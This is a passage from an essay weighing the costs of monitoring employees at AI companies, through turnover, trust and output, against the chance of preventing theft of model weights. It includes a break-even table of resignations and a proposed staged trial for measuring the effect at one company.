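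Call centers dominate the field studies because their work is easy to measure. For example, a field study in *The Invisible Eye?* linked more frequent performance assessments to better call quality. An operator handles dozens of similar calls a day, and a supervisor can score each of them. Nobody can score a researcher's day in the same way, so a finding that closer monitoring improves call quality is almost no evidence of how monitoring affects research.

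The other common participants are students. About half of the studies Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, before most people carried a smartphone or worked from home. Since then, people may have grown more tolerant of monitoring or more tired of it.

AI researchers differ from both groups in two ways. They can leave more easily, since several companies would hire them within weeks, so the same dissatisfaction should lead to more resignations. Their work also depends on trying things that might fail, and researchers who expect to have to explain every unusual file they open may stop reading outside their own projects. The resulting loss of ideas would be hard to notice, because no one would know what the researchers might otherwise have thought of.

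Many AI researchers think that theft of their work would be dangerous, and some at OpenAI complained for years that security was too weak. This gives them a reason to accept monitoring that waiters, for example, don't have. Other leading AI companies also monitor their staff, so moving to a competitor would do little to avoid it. Staff rarely notice most security monitoring.

I therefore expect the ordinary logging of files and logins to have little effect on researchers, perhaps less than the averages in the meta-analyses. Screen recording and automated reading of chat could easily have a larger effect, since they are more intrusive than most of the monitoring studied so far. These are guesses, because none of the research described here measured the effects of introducing security monitoring for engineers at an AI company.

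### Hiring, leaving and speaking up

Evidence on recruitment is thin. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarizes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which potential applicants were less likely to accept a job, and thought the company less ethical, when a description mentioned a high level of monitoring. Adding common justifications made no difference to how ethical the company seemed. This suggests that a well-written explanation may not solve the problem, though the study didn't test the justification of protecting a dangerous technology from foreign spies.

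Ethical Systems also cites research that links monitoring to higher turnover, but says the link may be indirect. Monitoring may make people less satisfied, which makes them more likely to leave. If both of these effects are weak, the overall effect on resignations will be weaker still.

A company might not notice even a costly rise in turnover caused by monitoring. If 500 of its 5,000 employees leave in a normal year, chance alone would move that number by more than 20 in either direction in about one year in three. If new monitoring raised the turnover rate from 10 to 10.5 percent, the company would lose another 25 people a year, and its figures would still look fairly normal. Exit interviews might help, but people who are leaving tend to give polite reasons.

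Monitoring's effect on employees' willingness to raise concerns may matter more than its effect on stress or performance, but there is less evidence about it. People dispute whether OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers discouraged open disagreement, but because that case involved dismissals, it doesn't show what monitoring alone would do. Fear of being monitored could also stop employees from admitting mistakes.

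Resentment could make monitoring less effective too, because companies find some insiders through reports from colleagues. For example, if software caught 30 percent of insiders and colleagues independently reported 50 percent, together they would find 65 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.5). If the company then added more intrusive software that caught 40 percent, but resentful staff reported only 40 percent, the total would fall to 64 percent.

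A company can reduce this risk by making it easy to report concerns and protecting the people who do. It should also tell them what happened afterwards, as far as it can. An employee who reports a suspicious request and hears nothing for six months is unlikely to report another, with or without monitoring.

### Comparing resignations with a missed theft

A company has to weigh these costs against the thefts that monitoring might prevent. The calculation below is rough, and every number in it is an assumption:

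- Losing an engineer who earns $1 million a year costs the company $1 million. This consists of $300,000 for recruitment, $500,000 for half a year without the work, and $200,000 while the replacement learns the job.
- Each year there is a 5 percent chance of a serious theft that the existing controls would miss.
- The new monitoring gives the company some chance of stopping that theft before it does any damage. Detecting it afterwards counts for nothing.
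- The software and the investigators are free.

If the theft has a 5 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, and the new monitoring has a 20 percent chance of stopping it, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. Ten extra resignations a year, at $1 million each, would cancel that benefit. The next table gives the break-even number of resignations for other assumptions.

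| Cost of the theft | 5% chance of stopping it | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.25 resignations a year | 1 | 2.5 |
| $1 billion | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
| $10 billion | 25 | 100 | 250 |

The range, from one resignation every four years to 250 a year, is too wide for the calculation to settle whether monitoring in general is worthwhile. The calculation is more useful for comparing tools. A cap on outgoing data from the servers that hold model weights might have a 50 percent chance of stopping a theft, and hardly anyone would resign over it. Recording everyone's screen might add 5 percent to what the other controls already achieve, and if a theft would cost $1 billion, three resignations a year would outweigh that benefit.

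The chance of a theft matters just as much. If it were 1 percent a year instead of 5, every number in the table would be one-fifth as large. No company knows the true chance, because none knows how many thefts it has missed.

Some losses can't be measured in dollars. A government that stole a leading model could use it for cyberattacks, and most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. Counting that harm would justify much more monitoring than the company's own losses do. A company that takes that harm seriously should accept some resignations over monitoring, even if they cost the company more than the monitoring saves it.

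Resignations can also cost more than assumed in the table. A leading researcher may be worth far more than $1 million to the company and may take several colleagues along. People who leave also remember what they worked on. California, where most of the leading US companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If monitoring meant to protect training methods drives a researcher to resign, a rival may learn some of those methods even if no file is copied.

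The largest uncertainty is probably how monitoring affects everyone who stays. Siegel and colleagues' 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between monitoring and performance runs from −0.06 to 0.03. Even correlations this close to zero could involve large sums. If the company's 5,000 employees earn an average of $500,000, their work is worth what they earn, and individual output has a standard deviation of 20 percent of the average, then a correlation of −0.06 would mean about 2.4 percent less output, or $60 million a year. A correlation of 0.03 would mean a gain of $30 million.

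Either figure is larger than the $10 million benefit in the example. A company could therefore estimate theft and resignations correctly and still make the wrong decision because it misjudged a change in output too small for any manager to notice. The interval comes mostly from studies of call centers and students, so the true range for researchers is probably wider.

### Measuring the effect at one company

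An AI company could replace some of these guesses with its own results by introducing a new tool in stages, much as the restaurants did. It would choose at random which teams get the tool first, tell everyone about the plan, and survey all the teams before and after the first ones get it. An outside firm should run the survey and give the company only group averages, or people who distrust the monitoring will distrust the survey too.

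A study would need about 800 people, half with the tool and half without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as a correlation of 0.1. Assigning the tool to whole teams instead of individuals would require more people, because teammates influence each other. A company of 5,000 could still run such a study. The survey could ask about stress, trust in the security team, and whether people would report a colleague's suspicious behavior or criticize a planned release in writing.

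Such a trial makes most sense for tools that are clearly intrusive but of doubtful security benefit, such as screen recording and language models that read chat. It would be foolish to leave half the model weights unprotected for six months to test the effect on engineers. If the company can't find 800 people willing to take part, that may itself be a sign of low trust.
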